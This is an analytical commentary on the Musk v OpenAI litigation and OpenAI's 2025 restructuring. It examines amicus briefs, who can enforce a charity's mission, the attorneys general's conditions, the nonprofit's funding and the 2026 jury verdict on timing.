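Encode had filed its brief on 27 December 2024 in support of Musk's request for a preliminary injunction. The judge accepted it and one from Delaware's attorney general, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary by a pseudonymous writer who is not a lawyer.

The court most likely treated the two briefs differently because they concerned different motions. A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction looks at evidence as well as law. She considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he will suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. Encode wrote almost entirely about the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers did not compare the two briefs, so this explanation is an inference from the legal tests.

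Other explanations for the difference are weaker. Encode's brief discussed more law than the former employees' brief seems to have, but it also used many facts, including opinion polls about AI and text messages from Altman. OpenAI and Microsoft had refused to consent to Encode's brief too, so consent doesn't explain the difference. Gonzalez Rogers wasn't hostile to outside briefs in general either, as she had accepted several in a 2020 case that Encode cited.

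### Was it the wrong filing?

Commenters on internet forums disagreed about whether the former employees should have filed the brief. Some said it was an attempt to get around the rules of evidence, and that Musk's lawyers should have called the former employees as witnesses instead. Others replied that the facts in the brief showed why nonprofit control mattered to the public, a subject Encode also addressed.

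The critics are right that a brief is a poor way to prove disputed facts. A witness testifies under oath, and the other side can cross-examine them. OpenAI's lawyers would have had obvious questions for Markov about his job at Anthropic and about how he knew what Altman had known. But the charge of evading the rules seems too harsh, since Lessig openly asked for permission and Encode had also put facts in its brief.

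The defenders are right that the material was relevant to the public interest, but by April 2025 the judge had finished considering that question for the injunction. The former employees would have had a better chance if they had presented the same facts during the winter. They would have had to work quickly, because OpenAI published its plan on 27 December and the judge heard the motion in early February. It is not clear why they filed when they did.

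An earlier brief might not have changed the result. Gonzalez Rogers agreed in March that preventing a breach of a charitable trust would be in the public interest, if a trust existed. She refused the injunction because she thought it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's emails and donations had created a trust. The former employees had joined OpenAI too late to know much about that.

Musk's lawyers called one of the former employees, Campbell, who goes by Rosie, as a witness at the trial in May 2026. She testified about her time as a safety employee, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury later sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

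## Can OpenAI's charitable mission be enforced, and by whom?

On 17 April 2025, six days after filing the former employees' brief, Lessig signed an open letter in his own name. Not for Private Gain (2025) urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing its business from the nonprofit's control. The signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, Geoffrey Hinton, and ten former OpenAI employees. Five of the ten (Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry) had also joined the brief.

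The letter is better evidence of Lessig's own views than the brief, in which he was arguing for clients. The letter's argument is much the same, though it is not clear how much of it, if any, he wrote. He seems to have said little else in public about how nonprofits should be governed.

### What a charity's directors must do

The signatories started from OpenAI's mission, which is its legal purpose under its articles of incorporation, as amended in April 2020. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose, so a decision that helps OpenAI build AGI first could still be a breach of duty if it makes AGI more dangerous.

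A charity's directors have much less freedom than those of an ordinary company, who can sell its factories and go into insurance if that pays better. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its particular goals and protect its assets. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

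The signatories therefore had to show that losing control of the business would threaten OpenAI's purpose. Their best evidence was OpenAI's own account of its structure. In 2019 the company said it had designed the for-profit arm to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors", and in 2023 Altman told the Senate that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. OpenAI could answer that it had changed its mind as AI became more expensive. But the signatories were right to ask what had changed between Altman's testimony in May 2023 and the restructuring plans of 2024.

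### Why a fair price was not enough

OpenAI had promised the nonprofit shares at a fair valuation, but the signatories thought this did not address their objection. Under the California cases they cited, a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, however worthy another use might be. OpenAI planned for the nonprofit to fund health care, education and science. The signatories compared this plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

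The signatories rejected the argument that the nonprofit would do better to give up control for money and spend it on making AGI safe. They replied that no sum could buy as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had. They cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about a charitable trust that wanted to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate company Hershey, in which the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. That decision does not bind courts in Delaware or California, but its reasoning arguably suits OpenAI better than Hershey. The Hershey trust supports a school, which it can do with money from any source, whereas OpenAI's purpose concerns the technology its business makes.

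They also doubted that the nonprofit would be paid for control at all, because OpenAI had put no separate value on it.

To show that OpenAI could not be trusted to put safety first, the letter's signatories listed things it had done under nonprofit control, such as failing to give its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised. These examples also weaken the case for keeping nonprofit control, since it did not prevent them. The signatories answered in a footnote that the remedy for a broken commitment is to enforce it, not remove it, but that works only if somebody is able and willing to go to court.

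### Who can go to court?

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the law relies mainly on attorneys general to hold them accountable. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there, as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI explains.

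Directors can often sue too. For California charities, section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code allows suits by the charity, its directors and officers, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets held in trust. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so this section does not settle who can sue it, but it shows how few parties such laws allow to sue.

A private person can also ask California's attorney general for "relator status", which is permission to sue on the public's behalf. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, denied their application in a decision served on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

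Musk therefore had to rely on his own position as a donor. A donor usually gives up any say over a gift, unless it came with conditions that created a trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Employees ordinarily have no right to enforce a charity's purpose, even if they joined because of it. Suppose an engineer turned down an extra $200,000 a year at a competitor because a charity controlled OpenAI. She might be able to sue over a promise made to her when she was recruited, if it was definite enough. But she would be suing for her own loss, and a court would probably award her money rather than put the nonprofit back in charge. Equity in the company would not help her much either, because it would give her a claim on the company's profits, not on the charity's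 assets.

Not for Private Gain calls for "parties with a special interest in the matter" to be able to enforce OpenAI's duty, but does not say whether employees would count. For now, an employee's best option is to tell an attorney general what she knows. If she reasonably believes the directors are breaking the law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would probably protect her from retaliation.

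### OpenAI's new plan

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business after all. The Delaware Department of Justice says the two attorneys general prompted the change. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI would replace its profit caps with ordinary stock.

In a follow-up that Lessig did not sign, some of the April letter's organisers explained why the nonprofit's "control" of the company might not mean much (Not for Private Gain, 2025). A controlling shareholder can usually choose a company's directors, but does not run the company. The directors might approve a lucrative product that harms the mission, because the law requires them to weigh shareholders' interests. The nonprofit could fire them, but their replacements would have the same legal duty and might make the same choice. The attorneys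 general could not step in directly, because their authority covers the nonprofit's board and not the company's.

The organisers wanted OpenAI to write the mission's priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation. They got this for decisions about safety and security. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The table compares the result with the April letter's demands. It draws on the two states' documents and Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which is the organisers' own assessment.

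| What the signatories wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | Only in safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit keeps control | It alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. |
| Attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest can enforce the duty | Attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties and their agreements with OpenAI. The agreements give employees no right to sue. |
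| Investors' profits stay capped | No caps. The nonprofit holds 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. |
| Most directors have no personal interest in the business | Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | The company must use the Charter's principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation |
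| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No |

### How the conditions would work

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. If OpenAI wanted to respond to a competitor's powerful new model with one that its own testers considered dangerous, the committee would have to consider only the mission, not the sales OpenAI would lose by waiting. If it approved the release for commercial reasons, an attorney general could argue in court that its members had breached their duty.

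If OpenAI lobbied against a law requiring every AI company to test its models more carefully, that could matter more for safety than any single release, but it might not count as a safety and security decision. If it didn't, the company's directors could weigh profits, and the attorneys general would have much weaker grounds for acting. The organisers regretted that the rule did not clearly cover lobbying.

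Even in the first case, somebody would have to find out why the committee approved the release. California's agreement requires senior company staff to be available to meet with the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. Those meetings will help, but OpenAI decides much of what it says in them. The document that defines the committee's powers is not public. Employees who saw how the decision was made could be the attorney general's best source, which is a strong practical reason to protect them.

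The overlap between the boards is a more basic problem. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two did not. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but training seems unlikely to make them willing to overrule their own decisions.

California's agreement also lets the nonprofit's board end its control of OpenAI by giving up the special shares that carry its powers. The attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the deal. The notice gives the attorney general enough time to prepare a lawsuit, but no power to veto the deal.

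The promise to stop competing looks even weaker. OpenAI left it out of its April 2026 statement of principles. California's agreement commits the company to publishing the Charter, but does not list changes to the Charter among the events that require 21 days' notice. If OpenAI keeps the old Charter on its website beside the new principles, it may comply with California's wording even if it no longer intends to keep the promise. Delaware's condition is somewhat stronger because it commits the company to using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission.

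### Is the mission better funded?

OpenAI argues that nothing essential has changed except the money. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the company would have the same mission as the nonprofit, which would control it and gain "expanded resources". The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI's lawyers put it at roughly $200 billion during the 2026 trial. OpenAI has pledged $25 billion for work on health and on technical ways to make society more resilient to AI. Sarah Eddy, one of its trial lawyers, told Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that the mission would not be feasible without for-profit partnerships and structures.

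She has a good point that OpenAI needed investors, since nobody was going to donate the sums needed to train the most advanced models. But that doesn't explain why investors had to get uncapped profits or why profit may outweigh the mission in decisions that aren't about safety.

Whether the nonprofit gained money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. In the earlier example, winning the AGI race is worth $3 trillion and investors' profits stop at $500 billion. The nonprofit would receive the remaining $2.5 trillion under the old structure, but $780 billion with its 26% under the new one. If OpenAI were worth only $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive almost nothing under the old structure and $130 billion under the new one. It would receive the same amount under either structure if OpenAI were worth about $676 billion.

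The real caps and the full terms of the right to extra shares are not public, but the example shows where each side's case is strongest. The nonprofit is probably better off if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and probably worse off if AGI is as lucrative as OpenAI used to predict, the outcome the caps were meant for.

The right to extra shares also gives the nonprofit a reason to want fast growth. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 price would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, so delaying a model could cost the nonprofit a lot of money.

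Critics told CalMatters that the nonprofit was only nominally in control and that the company could in many ways end up in charge (*OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, San Jose Inside). The Not for Private Gain organisers were less harsh, judging the result contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. Their assessment, which Lessig did not sign, seems right, provided the attorneys general use their powers.

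### The 2026 trial

Musk's claims went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit company. His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

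After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

Musk had three years to bring his charitable trust claim, and he filed in August 2024. He said the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed OpenAI's profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Microsoft's lawyers reminded the jury of a 2020 post in which Musk complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

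That verdict concerned only what Musk knew and when. The jury stopped at the first question on the form, so it never decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. A juror could have believed that OpenAI betrayed its mission in 2019 and still have voted against Musk because he waited five years to sue.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, called the decision "substantive" rather than technical. Eddy said the evidence on timing largely overlapped with the defence on the merits, since both relied on Musk having known early that the mission would need billions of dollars. That overlap may mean Musk would have lost anyway, but it is not a finding that OpenAI adhered to its mission.

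The verdict also does not stop an attorney general from suing. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust (Government Code section 12596), far longer than Musk had. But Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, so he would have trouble challenging it now unless OpenAI had given him inaccurate information. He could more easily sue over a later breach, such as a safety committee ignoring its duty.

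Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still unresolved, so he asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal before she resolved them. OpenAI opposed the request, which was still pending on 22 May. If Musk won an appeal on timing, he would still have to prove that his donations had created a trust, a question Gonzalez Rogers had called a toss-up in 2025.
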